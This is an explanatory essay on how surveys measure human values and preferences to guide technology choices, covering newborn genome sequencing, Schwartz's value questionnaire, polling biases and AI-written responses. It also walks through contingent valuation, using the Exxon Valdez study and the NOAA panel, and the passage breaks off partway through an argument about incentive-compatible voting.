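# Surveys of human values as a guide to technology choices, and the reliability of stated preferences

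## What people say, what they choose and what they endorse on reflection

Researchers survey human values by asking people questions or watching what they do, to find out what matters to them and how much. Governments use the results to decide which technologies to fund or permit, health services use them to decide which tests and treatments to offer, and companies use them to design products. The methods include opinion polls, questions about how much people would pay, hypothetical choices between products, long interviews and citizens' assemblies. Their results often conflict, partly because of measurement error and partly because "what people value" can mean at least four things: what people say they want, what they choose, what guides them without their putting it into words, and what they endorse after thinking it over.

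All four matter in England's decision about whether the National Health Service (NHS) should offer to sequence every newborn baby's genome. Babies there already have a heel-prick blood test that can detect 10 rare conditions, but sequencing, which reads the baby's DNA, could detect far more. The Generation Study, run by the public body Genomics England with the NHS, is looking for about 200 treatable conditions. It had recruited 52,000 of its intended 100,000 babies by March 2026, according to Digital Health's *Major genomics data study hits recruitment milestone* (2026). The NHS's ten-year plan includes an ambition for universal sequencing by 2035, but the decision is still open, and Genomics England's *25 000 babies join groundbreaking generation study* presents the study as evidence for a future policy choice. In July 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care announced universal screening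 for a single genetic condition, spinal muscular atrophy, in *Every baby in England to get life-saving genetic test from birth* (2026).

To settle the larger question, the NHS could ask parents what they value. In *Principles of Genomic Newborn Screening Programs*, Downie, Halliday and colleagues (2021) reviewed 14 articles on interest in newborn sequencing, most of which concerned a hypothetical offer. In one, researchers questioned 514 American parents within 48 hours of a birth and found that 83% were at least somewhat interested (18% extremely, 28% very and 37% somewhat). In a follow-up 2 to 28 months after the birth, 76% still had some interest. These are stated preferences, which researchers infer from people's answers to questions, including questions about hypothetical choices.

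The NHS could instead observe what parents do when the offer is real. A preference inferred from a choice with real consequences is called a revealed preference. Genetti, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Parental interest in genomic sequencing of newborns*, described recruitment to the BabySeq Project, a randomised trial in Boston hospitals. Of the 3,860 families the team approached, 402 came to an information session and 268 (6.9%) enrolled.

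A revealed preference is a preference for a particular offer, including its paperwork and timing, so the gap between the 83% of parents who say yes and the 7% who follow through does not show that the rest were insincere. Enrolling in BabySeq meant a session of about 45 minutes with a genetic counsellor in the first days after a birth, a blood draw from the baby, a return visit to the hospital and a series of surveys. As Holm, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) explained in *The BabySeq project*, families also had only an even chance of sequencing, since half went into a comparison group. Of the 1,760 declining families whose reasons were studied, 58% did not want to take part in any research. Parents have accepted offers on easier terms far more often. In *Feasibility and Acceptability of a Newborn Screening Program Using Targeted Next-Generation Sequencing*, a study at a maternity hospital in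 southern Belgium, investigators spoke to parents face to face about a test for 165 early-onset, treatable diseases, and 90.5% of the parents of 4,425 children accepted. The NeoGen study enrolled 86.4% of 4,709 eligible newborns, according to *A Genomic Sequencing Approach to Newborn Mass Screening and Its Opportunities*.

Other influences on parents may never come up in an answer, but comparing groups can still reveal them. In the American survey, shortly after the birth, parents were less interested in sequencing if anyone had raised a concern about the baby's health. At the follow-up, parents who had heard such a concern were more interested than the rest. One guess is that parents in the first days wanted to protect themselves from more bad news, and that later they wanted answers. If so, that wish for protection was a tacit value, meaning one that guides a person's judgments or choices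 without being put into words. Questionnaires are poorly suited to finding tacit values because someone has to think of the question first. *Designing inclusive newborn sequencing research* describes interviews with parents from communities that genetic studies under-represent, and the parents expressed preferences about the study's procedures that the researchers might not otherwise have anticipated.

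Finally, the NHS could give people time and information before asking what they think. An articulated value is one that a person puts into words and endorses after reflection. Before the Generation Study began, 133 people in the UK took part in five online events with expert presentations, case studies and tasks to think about between events. Genomics England and the UK National Screening Committee's *Implications of whole genome sequencing for newborn screening (executive summary)* (2021) records that their support for sequencing was conditional. They found it acceptable to look for a wider set of diseases if these affected the child early in life and treatments could cure, prevent or slow them. They also wanted counselling for families who received a diagnosis and protection against insurers and employers using the results.

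By comparison, in a survey of 88 American families in paediatricians' waiting rooms, also in the review by Downie and colleagues, 97% wanted screening for as many conditions as possible, and 84% thought it should extend to untreatable ones. The two groups lived in different countries and answered different questions, so we cannot attribute all of the difference to reflection. A randomised comparison provides better evidence. Researchers gave 1,000 American women who were pregnant or planning a pregnancy either educational material alone or the same material with an exercise for clarifying their values. The women who did the exercise had stronger intentions to consent to sequencing. So reflection can raise enthusiasm as well as qualify it, although we cannot tell from this result alone whether the exercise helped the women find a view they already had or helped to create one.

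### Preference, attitude and value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular person prefers X to Y. In psychology, an attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one thing, such as newborn sequencing, not necessarily compared with anything else. A value is a standard, such as privacy, fairness or the health of one's children, that a person applies to many different things.

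A parent may value privacy, have a negative attitude to genetic databases, and prefer the heel-prick test to sequencing if sequencing means that someone will store her baby's DNA. If the programme agreed to delete the data, she might prefer sequencing instead, without changing her attitude to databases or valuing privacy any less. Values tend to be the most stable of the three and preferences the least, because a preference depends on which options are available and on their details. The definitions don't require this, and people sometimes change their values or keep a preference for life.

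Two parents may both decline sequencing, one because of privacy concerns and the other because of exhaustion. They have the same preference, but a stricter data law would change the first parent's mind and a later appointment would change the second's. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preference a "thin" concept for this reason in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a critique of building AI systems to satisfy human preferences. A preference ranks two options without showing why one comes out ahead, so it is a weak guide to what the same person would want from a new set of options. They also point out that the ranking can represent a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgment, so a figure for "parents' preferences" means little unless its author specifies which of these it measures.

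### Three consistency conditions

An analyst can turn a person's preferences into a ranking or a score only if those preferences meet three conditions. The notation A ≽ B means that the person regards A as at least as good as B.

A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda does not have complete preferences. She is not simply indifferent, because then a small bonus attached to one option would settle the matter, and here it probably would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that more knowledge or thought would close in exactly one way, gaps that could close in several ways, and gaps that cannot close at all. A questionnaire with no box for "I can't say" records a preference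 in all three cases. Such gaps may be common. In a survey of 1,342 American adults, about a third wanted newborn screening only for treatable conditions, a third wanted it for untreatable ones too, and the rest had no opinion.

Preferences are transitive if, whenever someone likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, they also like A at least as much as C. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A violates this. If she will pay 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers, a dealer can take her from A to C to B and back to A, leaving her with the same stamp and 30 cents less. Such cycles can arise when people compare different pairs on different features. A parent looking at three screening programmes might compare the first pair on accuracy, the second on the number of conditions and the third on privacy, and end up with cyclic preferences. A survey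 that shows each respondent only one pair cannot detect this.

Invariance requires that the ranking stay the same when only the description of the options changes. It fails for a parent who accepts a test that "correctly clears 99 of every 100 healthy babies" but refuses one that "gives a false alarm for one healthy baby in every 100". *AI-megeddon*, a short University of Stirling commentary on survey design, describes as a general finding that stated preferences shift with superficial changes to a question. They also shift less than they should when the substance changes, so stable answers are not enough to show that a survey is reliable.

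If preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, an analyst can give each option a number u such that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. Invariance ensures that this number does not depend on how the option is worded. Philosophers dispute whether a rational person must meet all these conditions. The stamp dealer's trick, for instance, works only if the collector keeps paying regardless of what she has already lost, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that incomplete preferences can be reasonable. The dispute hardly matters for measurement, because a score that ranks two options for someone who does not rank them is wrong, whether or not she has good reasons for leaving them unranked.

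### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure.

A survey question can be highly reliable without being a valid forecast of uptake. Suppose a hospital asks 100 parents whether they would accept sequencing, and asks them again a month later. The first time 83 say yes, the second time 82 do, and 95 give the same answer both times. When the hospital then offers sequencing, 40 accept.

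A simple model separates the two problems. Let the survey result be

x = t + b + e

where t is the true quantity (here 40%), b is an error that recurs every time, and e is random error that varies from one survey to the next. Reliability depends on e being small. Validity also requires a small b. A larger sample helps only with e: going from 100 parents to 1,000 cuts the standard error of an 83% result from about 3.8 percentage points to 1.2, and leaves the gap of 43 points where it was. Large surveys can therefore give very precise wrong answers.

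The newborn figures (83% interested at birth, 76% months later and 6.9% enrolling) seem to fit this pattern, but only loosely, because the surveys give totals for groups, which can stay level while many individuals change their minds in opposite directions. More importantly, the size of b depends on what t is supposed to be, so a survey is valid or invalid only for a particular purpose. The 83% figure is far too high as a forecast of enrolment in the Boston trial, but it would have been slightly too low as a forecast of acceptance in the Belgian hospital.

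### Three uses of the measurements

One purpose is to predict how many people will take up a technology if someone offers it. The best evidence is behaviour under the terms of the planned service, as in the Belgian study. Satisfaction among users is much weaker evidence, because a forecast also has to include people who refuse. UCL's *Generation Study Process and Impact Evaluation* (2025) found that nearly all of 233 parents whose babies had a clear result felt well informed and would recommend the test, but these parents had already agreed to take part. Recruiting staff reported that those who refused worried about how long the study would keep the data, what it would use the data for and how taking part might affect their insurance.

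Another purpose is to estimate who gains and who loses, and by how much. High uptake is not enough to show this, since many people may take a test that does them little good. UCL therefore studies costs and clinical benefit separately from parents' opinions. It put the cost at £1,208 per newborn, or £963 without the steps that only a research study needs. By March 2026 the programme had returned 36,000 results, of which 128 indicated a possible condition. At the lower cost, that is roughly £270,000 of testing for each baby flagged. Whether the money is well spent depends partly on how much early treatment helps those children. Measuring that requires comparing them with similar children diagnosed in the usual way, and so far there are too few cases to conclude much. It also depends on how much weight a year of better health should have against a false alarm or a month of parental anxiety.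 Preferences matter here as weights on outcomes, which a survey of interest in a test does not measure.

The remaining purpose is to decide what ought to be done. People's wishes for themselves are an unreliable guide even to their own views on policy. *Parental Attitudes Toward Standard Newborn Screening and Newborn Genomic Sequencing* reports on 248 parents in BabySeq, all of whom had volunteered for the trial. Three months after receiving their results, they rated the idea that every newborn should be sequenced at 3.60 on a five-point scale, against 4.67 for standard screening. In a Canadian survey, support for the policy was higher than personal interest, with 80% interested in expanded screening and 95% saying the health service should offer it even if they themselves would decline. A policy decision needs evidence of people's views as citizens, and it also needs an argument, because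 what people want does not by itself establish what anyone should do. Newborn sequencing is harder still to decide on because the person whose genome it is cannot answer a survey. According to the Genomics Education Programme's *The Generation Study*, the children will be about 16 when researchers first ask them whether they wish to remain in the study.

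## Value questionnaires and opinion polls about technology

In a value questionnaire, people report what matters to them in life as a whole, usually without reference to technology. In an opinion poll about technology, they give their views on a particular product or policy. An NHS planner could use a questionnaire to learn how much parents care about security or independence, and a poll to learn whether they want newborn sequencing. Questionnaire answers only weakly predict poll answers. Better prediction would be useful because values change slowly while new technologies keep arriving.

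### Schwartz's questionnaire

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz devised the model of values used most often in cross-cultural research, according to the review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*. He sorts values into ten groups: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people one knows) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

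Schwartz's first questionnaire asked people to rate more than 50 abstract terms, such as "social justice", as guiding principles in their lives. Respondents with little schooling found this hard, so he wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which uses short descriptions of other people. A portrait of self-direction includes the sentence "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him", while a portrait of power describes someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things. Respondents mark how much each person is like them, on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The European Social Survey, which interviews people across Europe every two years, uses 21 portraits, which take five or six minutes to answer. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) gives the reasoning behind the portraits, which goes back to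 the survey's beginnings in the early 2000s.

The portraits never mention values, which Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) consider an advantage because people's values may be tacit. The method can measure tacit values only if people recognise them in a description of someone else.

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, a pattern he found in samples from 67 countries. Neighbouring values, such as stimulation and hedonism, have similar motives, and a person can often pursue both in one action. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Self-direction and stimulation lie opposite security, conformity and tradition, because someone who seeks novelty will often have to break with custom. Power and achievement lie opposite universalism and benevolence. The theory predicts that if enthusiasm for new gadgets correlates most strongly with stimulation, its correlation with the other values will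 fall steadily in both directions round the circle and be lowest on the far side.

Before comparing people, researchers have to deal with the fact that some give high marks to everything. Suppose Ana's average mark over all the portraits is 5.2 and she gives security a 5, while Ben's average is 3 and he gives security a 4. Ana has the higher raw score, but security is slightly below average among her values and well above average among Ben's. Centring subtracts each person's own mean:

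centred score = score for the value − the person's mean score over all items

This gives Ana −0.2 and Ben +1. Schwartz's main argument for the correction is that people act on trade-offs between values, so their choices depend on each value's relative importance. In many analyses he instead keeps the uncorrected scores and controls for each person's mean, for the same purpose. But the correction makes someone who cares deeply about everything indistinguishable from someone who just likes high numbers, and centred scores cannot show that a population has come to care more about all ten values.

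### Repeating the questionnaire, and translating it

Researchers tested how repeatable the scores are by giving the questionnaire twice to students in Israel, two weeks apart, and to students in Germany, six weeks apart. The correlations between the two rounds ranged from 0.66 for self-direction to 0.88 for security in Israel, and from 0.62 for benevolence to 0.82 for achievement in Germany. If the students' values stayed the same between rounds, a correlation of 0.62 means that random error made up about 38% of the variation in scores. That much error is tolerable in a study of thousands of people, where errors largely cancel out, but too much for a company tailoring a product to one person's score.

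Comparisons between countries are harder. A simple model of a person's answer to one item is

answer = τ + λv + e

where v is how much the person holds the value, λ is how strongly the item responds to it, τ is a baseline for the item, and e is random error. If λ is the same everywhere, researchers can compare how a value relates to age or voting in different countries. To compare national averages they also need τ to be the same. If a translator makes the portrait of a cautious person sound a little more admirable in Polish than in Spanish, Poles will seem to value security more even if they don't.

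Schwartz and Cieciuch tested a longer version of the questionnaire, which divides the circle into 19 narrower values, on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and 32 language versions. For almost all the values, λ was similar enough across groups. They had not expected τ to match, since it rarely does in such a large comparison. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, found that the longer version also worked consistently among 9,590 people in China. The short European version does less well. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes earlier studies that could separate only seven of the ten values with it and could not establish a common τ even for those. Ranking European countries by how much they value security may therefore mean very little.

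Two other questionnaires are widely used. The World Values Survey began in 1981 and has reached about 100 countries. It covers religion, politics, family and work, and includes direct questions about whether science and technology make life better. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much weight people give to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity when they judge right and wrong. A purity score might help explain why someone objects to gene editing even after hearing that it is safe.

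Researchers can easily mistake reactions to current events for values, as one set of questions associated with the World Values Survey shows. The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart asked people to choose among four goals for their country: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. He classed those who chose order and prices as materialists and those who chose the other two as postmaterialists. Schwartz cites a study in which replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed the number of people in each class. The jobs version produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices version produced more when inflation was high.

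### From general values to particular technologies

Schwartz's best evidence about a technology comes from a survey of Italians taken when only a third of them had a mobile phone. Phone users gave more importance than non-users to stimulation, hedonism, self-direction and achievement, and less to tradition, conformity and security, as Schwartz's circle of values predicts. The differences were more than a quarter of a standard deviation for most of these values, but only 0.10 for security and 0.06 for conformity. Respondents also described phones as fun, exciting and liberating, so the values were probably predicting a taste for new things. Now that almost everyone has a phone, the same values can hardly separate users from non-users.

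Values are weaker predictors of most everyday behaviour. In a South African sample of 3,210 people, the strongest correlation between any of the ten values and drinking alcohol was −0.18, for tradition. Squaring that gives about 3% of the variation in drinking. Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, describe the correlations in this field as usually weak to moderate, and propose that they are stronger among people who consider the value important. Measurement error also hides part of the relationship. If R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, then

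observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

so with reliabilities of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.4 appears as 0.28. Even 0.4 would leave most of the behaviour unexplained.

A value questionnaire might work better if it named the technology. *In Pursuit of Privacy* (Carter, d'Aquin and colleagues, 2023) asked 273 smartphone users to rate Schwartz's ten values from 1 to 9 twice, once for their lives in general and once for deciding whether to download an app. A program then grouped people with similar answers. The general ratings produced three recognisable types: adventurers, goal-setters and helpful neighbours. The app ratings produced only two groups, people who cared a lot about every value and people who did not care much about any. Differences in how people used the scale would produce roughly the same result, although some people may really have cared less about an app for weight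 loss or for mapping litter.

The team then built a mock app store that warned users when an app's data collection did not suit their type. Of the 77 people whose sessions the team could analyse, 35 ended up with apps that nearly all suited their type. The study had no comparison group without the warnings. Participants also wanted apps to be useful and efficient, qualities that are not among Schwartz's ten values.

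A much smaller test, *Does Domain Change the Opinion of Individuals on Human Values?* (Obie, Shahin and colleagues, 2021), had eight people rank ten of Schwartz's statements and then ten statements about health apps. The rankings differed, but so did more than the subject of the statements. Schwartz's statement on benevolence is about wanting to help the people around you. Its counterpart is a complaint from an app review about a company that sold a customer's data and lied about deleting the account. Someone could care a great deal about one and little about the other without any change in values. So the evidence that people's priorities change with the technology is suggestive at best, and a planner who wants to know what parents think of newborn sequencing will have to ask them about it specifically.

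### Who answers a poll, and how

Two surveys by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, illustrate the problem of sampling. For the first, the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025 (The Decoder, *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*). According to Anthropic (2026), 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, and 64% feared that AI would cost people their jobs. Because the sample is so large, the random error in the 48% is about 0.2 percentage points. The second survey, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, is larger and covers 159 countries, but its participants were Claude users who accepted an invitation to talk to an AI interviewer. It records those users' hopes and fears in detail but leaves out people who don't use Claude.

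Pollsters correct unbalanced samples by weighting. If young people are 10% of the sample and 20% of the population, each young respondent counts double. This works for characteristics the pollster knows about, such as age and education, but it does not help if people who enjoy answering surveys online are more at ease with AI than others of the same age and education.

A biased answer can also come from the right person. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Suppose a pollster asks half the sample whether AI companies should need a licence to release a new model, and the other half whether they should be free to release one without a licence. In the first half 62% agree, and in the second half 53% do. Let a be the share who agree with anything and p the share of everyone else who favour licences. Then

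agreement with licences = a + (1 − a)p

agreement with no licences = a + (1 − a)(1 − p)

If a is the share of people who agree with any statement, the shares agreeing with the two versions add up to 1 + a. Here they add up to 1.15, so about 15% of people agree with anything, and support for licences among the others is about 55%. A pollster who asked only one version would have reported a clear majority for whichever policy the statement favoured. Asking people to choose between the two policies avoids most of the problem.

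People may also give the answer that makes them look good. Schwartz cites studies from Finland and Israel in which people who tried to present themselves well did not rate values as more important than others did, but many questions about technology are more embarrassing than a value portrait. A researcher can use a list experiment to estimate how many employees have passed off a chatbot's work as their own. Half the sample sees four harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them. The other half sees the same four plus the embarrassing one. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of people have done it, and nobody has had to admit it. This estimate is much less precise than one from a direct question, so the method needs a large sample.

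Other respondents have no opinion but give one anyway. Political scientists call these answers non-attitudes. In the best-known demonstration, in Cincinnati in the 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked people whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975. No such act existed, but about a third of respondents took a side. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. Their answers were not necessarily random, since someone who distrusts the government can make a reasonable guess about a "Public Affairs Act". Still, a poll on a real but obscure AI bill will collect many answers of this kind, and readers will not be able to tell them from considered views by looking at the percentages. A "don't know" option helps, but it also lets some people with real but hesitant opinions skip the question.

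### The same word with different meanings

Open questions let people say what matters to them without choosing from a pollster's list. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 open-ended answers from PRISM, a survey that another team conducted in late 2023 among English-speaking online workers from 75 countries. Each person wrote a few sentences about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

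Most of those who asked for truth used only general words such as "factual" or "accurate". Among the rest, some wanted the AI to present every side and let them decide, while others wanted it to rely on experts and reputable sources. A smaller group mentioned science or peer review, and others wanted it to state unpopular truths without "political correctness". On vaccines or immigration, a developer could satisfy some of these people only by annoying others, so knowing that half of users want truthful AI gives the developer little guidance.

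Some requests contradicted each other. About 15% of respondents mentioned whether AI should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not.

These percentages are rough, because someone has to decide what each answer means. A second person independently classified a tenth of the answers, and the two classifiers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.49. Kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

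so 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. If two people would agree on 80% of cases by chance, a kappa of 0.49 means that they actually agreed on about 90%.

The question may also have shaped the answers. It suggested that people might want AI to behave differently in professional work and in storytelling, and respondents often mentioned that contrast. No version of the question left out the hint, so there is no way to know how many would have thought of the contrast themselves. Omissions are also hard to interpret. Only 2% asked for privacy, but many people who want it probably took it for granted or did not think of it in the few minutes they spent on the question.

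Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 of the conversations between PRISM participants and AI models. Twelve responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the user preferred the answer with the most mistakes. These users may still have cared about truth, since they may not have known which answer was true.

### Forecasts that look like values

Opposition to a technology can come from what people value or from what they expect to happen. A simple way to write this is

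support = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + ...

where each p is how likely someone thinks an outcome is, and each v is how good or bad the person thinks it would be. Suppose two people both rate new cures at +10 and mass unemployment at −10, and both give AI a 60% chance of producing cures. If one puts the chance of mass unemployment at 20% and the other at 70%, their totals are +4 and −1. They would give opposite answers to a poll on AI although their values are identical.

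In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026, *The AI expectations gap*) asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff mostly the same questions and found large differences of this kind. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups seem to reason alike about jobs but disagree about how capable AI will become.

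If Anthropic's staff and the public disagreed about an AI policy, the cause could be different forecasts rather than different values. A pollster could separate the two explanations by asking people to assume a particular outcome, such as AI doing half of all office work by 2030, and then asking which policy they would want. Unlike values, forecasts can also be checked against events, in this case by 2031.

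### Weighing happiness against suffering

Some people who plan for the very long term work mainly on preventing human extinction, and others on preventing futures that contain a great deal of suffering. Which is more important depends partly on how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering, and one proposal is to survey people about this. Respondents would imagine creating a world with 100 people in extreme suffering and X people living in a utopia, and would give the smallest X that would make the world worth creating. An answer of 10,000 would mean that the respondent requires 100 happy lives for each life of suffering. If some respondents answer that no number is enough, researchers would have to report medians, because that answer can't be averaged.

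Whether a person has reason to want humanity to survive also depends on what they expect the future to be like. Someone who requires 100 happy lives for each terrible one has reason to want survival if they expect 1,000 happy lives for each terrible one, but not if they expect only ten.

It is doubtful whether people can answer such questions meaningfully. Happiness and suffering have no natural unit, and the answer will depend on what the respondent imagines. The same person might refuse a minute of torture in exchange for years of happiness but accept a week of depression for one good afternoon. Asking about "preserving" a world instead of "creating" one would probably change the number, because many people feel differently about destroying something than about never making it. People are also bad at responding to scale. If they judge by proportion, replacing 100 sufferers with a million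 should multiply X by 10,000, but many people will think of both as "a lot".

One possible check is to give several hundred people about 30 dilemmas. If those who demand unusually high numbers in half of the dilemmas also do so in the other half, a general attitude to suffering probably influences their answers, even if the numbers are arbitrary. The survey could then show who gives more weight to suffering than others do, though not how much weight anyone gives it.

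### Answers written by AI

All of these methods depend on a person answering, which is no longer a safe assumption online. In a survey of users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, Simone Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that about a third had used AI to help them answer open-ended questions. The AI-written answers were more alike and more positive than the answers people wrote themselves. The same year, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that could complete whole surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of the standard attention checks, simple instructions pollsters include to catch careless respondents.

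Westwood showed that fake respondents are possible, but not how common they are. Even a modest number could distort a poll. If half of the real respondents support a policy, and AI writes a tenth of the answers and supports it 90% of the time, the poll will show 54% support. A larger sample from the same website will not fix this. Fakes could do even more damage in studies like PRISM, where the variety of the answers is the main finding, because they would make people seem to agree more than they do.

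Researchers can block pasting, record how people type, or hide instructions in the page that only a program would read. These measures catch lazy cheating, but someone building an agent to complete surveys can design it to get past them. Controlling who can take the survey is safer, for example by choosing addresses at random, inviting people by post and checking their identity. For the most important questions, pollsters can return to face-to-face interviews, though these cost far more per answer and bring back some of the embarrassment that online surveys had removed.

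## Surveys that ask people what they would pay

A poll can show that most parents want newborn sequencing without showing whether they want it enough to justify nearly £1,000 a baby. To compare a benefit with its cost, economists try to express both in money. Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get something. Sales of bread at different prices are a good guide to people's willingness to pay for it. For goods with no market price, such as clean rivers, economists use contingent valuation, a survey that asks people what they would pay. It is called contingent because the answers depend on the plan the researchers describe.

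Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, puts the number of such studies in the thousands, across more than 130 countries and on subjects from vaccine policy in Africa to river pollution in China. Most of the estimates are used in cost–benefit analyses, where a benefit without a figure can easily count as zero. But the method became famous, and drew most of its critics, because of a lawsuit over an oil spill.

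### The Exxon Valdez study

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Fishermen and hotel owners could show how much income they had lost. Most Americans had never visited the Sound and never would, but they might still have cared about it. Passive use value is economists' term for the value people place on something they don't use. In the same year a federal appeals court ruled that polluters could owe compensation for lost passive use value. People's behaviour shows almost nothing about the size of such a loss, so the state of Alaska, which was preparing to sue Exxon, paid for a survey.

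Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe their survey in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*. They spent 18 months developing the questions, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Professional interviewers then visited a random sample of American homes and questioned 1,043 people, a response rate of 75.2%. Each interview lasted about 40 minutes, and interviewers spent almost half of that time explaining the problem and the proposed solution, using maps and photographs. They said that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that it threatened no species with extinction, and that scientists expected the bird populations to recover within three to five years. They then described a ten-year plan to prevent another such spill, in which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound. A special tax on oil companies would help fund the plan, and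 every household would also pay a one-time tax.

Each respondent heard one price, chosen at random, and said whether they would vote for the plan. At $10, 67% said they would, and the share fell to 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120. Whenever the team had to choose between two defensible designs, it chose the one more likely to lower the result. Interviewers showed no pictures of oiled birds, mentioned respectable reasons for voting no, and later let people who had weakly supported the plan change their minds. The analysts counted "not sure" as a no.

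Interviewers also asked about a second price, higher after a yes and lower after a no. The team used the two answers to estimate a median of $30, the price at which half of households would support the plan. Multiplying this by the roughly 91 million English-speaking households in the country gave $2.8 billion. By comparison, an estimate of the lost recreation in the Sound was $4 million.

The median predicts the result of a vote, but it does not reflect how much the keenest supporters would pay. The total that all households would pay is the number of households times the mean. A cautious estimate of the mean was $53.60, for a total of $4.87 billion, and a less cautious one was $79.20, for a total of $7.19 billion. The same interviews therefore support damages two and a half times as high as the figure Alaska received.

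The median also depends on people's reasons for their votes. About 18% of respondents protested without prompting that Exxon or the oil companies should pay for everything, and these people were much more likely to refuse. Their votes were partly about fairness and do not show that they thought the Sound was worthless. If they had voted like similar people who did not protest, the median would have been $37. Some respondents also voted on a different plan from the one described, because they doubted that the ships would work or imagined a larger or smaller spill. Correcting only for the doubts raises the median to $42, and correcting only for the imagined spill size lowers it to $27. With all three corrections it is $48.

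Carson, Hanemann and colleagues repeated the survey with new respondents in 1993 and got almost the same result, as they report in *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?* (1996). Using first votes only, the cautious estimate of the mean amount people would pay was $52.81, compared with $52.80 two years earlier. Some respondents voted on paper and put the ballot in a sealed box so that the interviewer could not see it. This made no significant difference, which suggests that few people had said yes just to please the interviewer.

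Exxon settled out of court for $1 billion in damages, on top of more than $2 billion it had spent on the response and restoration. No judge ruled on the survey, and nobody can say how much it influenced the settlement. The Coast Guard adopted an escort scheme much like the one described in the interviews, and one of the escort ships later pushed a tanker with faulty steering away from rocks when it was about 100 feet from them.

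### The panel's conditions

Exxon had meanwhile sponsored its own research, which concluded that contingent valuation was unreliable. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing the rules on damages for future spills, needed to know whether the method was reliable, so it appointed a panel led by two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow.

Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, found several of the critics' arguments compelling, including one about surveys that value each programme separately. A household might say it would pay $50 to prevent a particular spill, but if it said the same about 100 environmental programmes, it would owe $5,000. Each answer might be honest if that programme were the only one on offer, but the total would be absurd. An official who adds up the results of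 separate surveys can therefore justify far more spending than the public would accept.

The panel wanted researchers to use random samples, interview people in person if possible, and ask them to vote on a plan at a stated price. Researchers should describe the plan accurately, remind people of similar places that the oil had not touched and of other uses for their money, and prefer the design that gives the lower figure. The panel put the burden of proof on the researchers. It would consider a survey unreliable if many people refused to answer, if they did not understand the task or believe that nature would recover as described, or if their answers did not respond adequately to the size of the damage. It would also consider a survey unreliable if researchers did not ask people why they voted as they did, or if the reasons people gave had nothing to do with the plan's cost or value.

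The panel concluded that under these conditions the estimates were "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". Lawyers could then argue about them in court, as they do about other damages. The panel still expected people to overstate what they would pay and saw no mechanical way to correct for it.

### Why ask for a vote

Asking people for the most they would pay would be simpler, but small details of the question can change their answers because hardly anyone has ever had to put a price on a coastline. People also have an incentive to exaggerate, because someone who wants the plan to go ahead can name a huge sum without having to pay it.

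A vote at a fixed price removes that incentive under certain conditions. Suppose the plan is worth v to a respondent and would cost her a tax of A, and that a yes from her raises the chance of the plan going ahead by d. Then

expected gain from saying yes = d(v − A)

Suppose a survey asks a woman whether she supports a plan that would be paid for by a tax. If she thinks saying yes makes the plan more likely to go ahead, she gains by saying yes when the plan is worth more to her than the tax, and loses by it when the plan is worth less. She can therefore do no better than answer truthfully. If she thinks the survey will have no influence, she gains nothing from either answer, so she has no reason to lie, but also no reason to think hard or be honest.

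The payment must also be compulsory. If she could refuse to pay later, a yes would only increase her chance of getting an offer, and her expected gain would be

d × (v − A) if v is greater than A, and 0 otherwise

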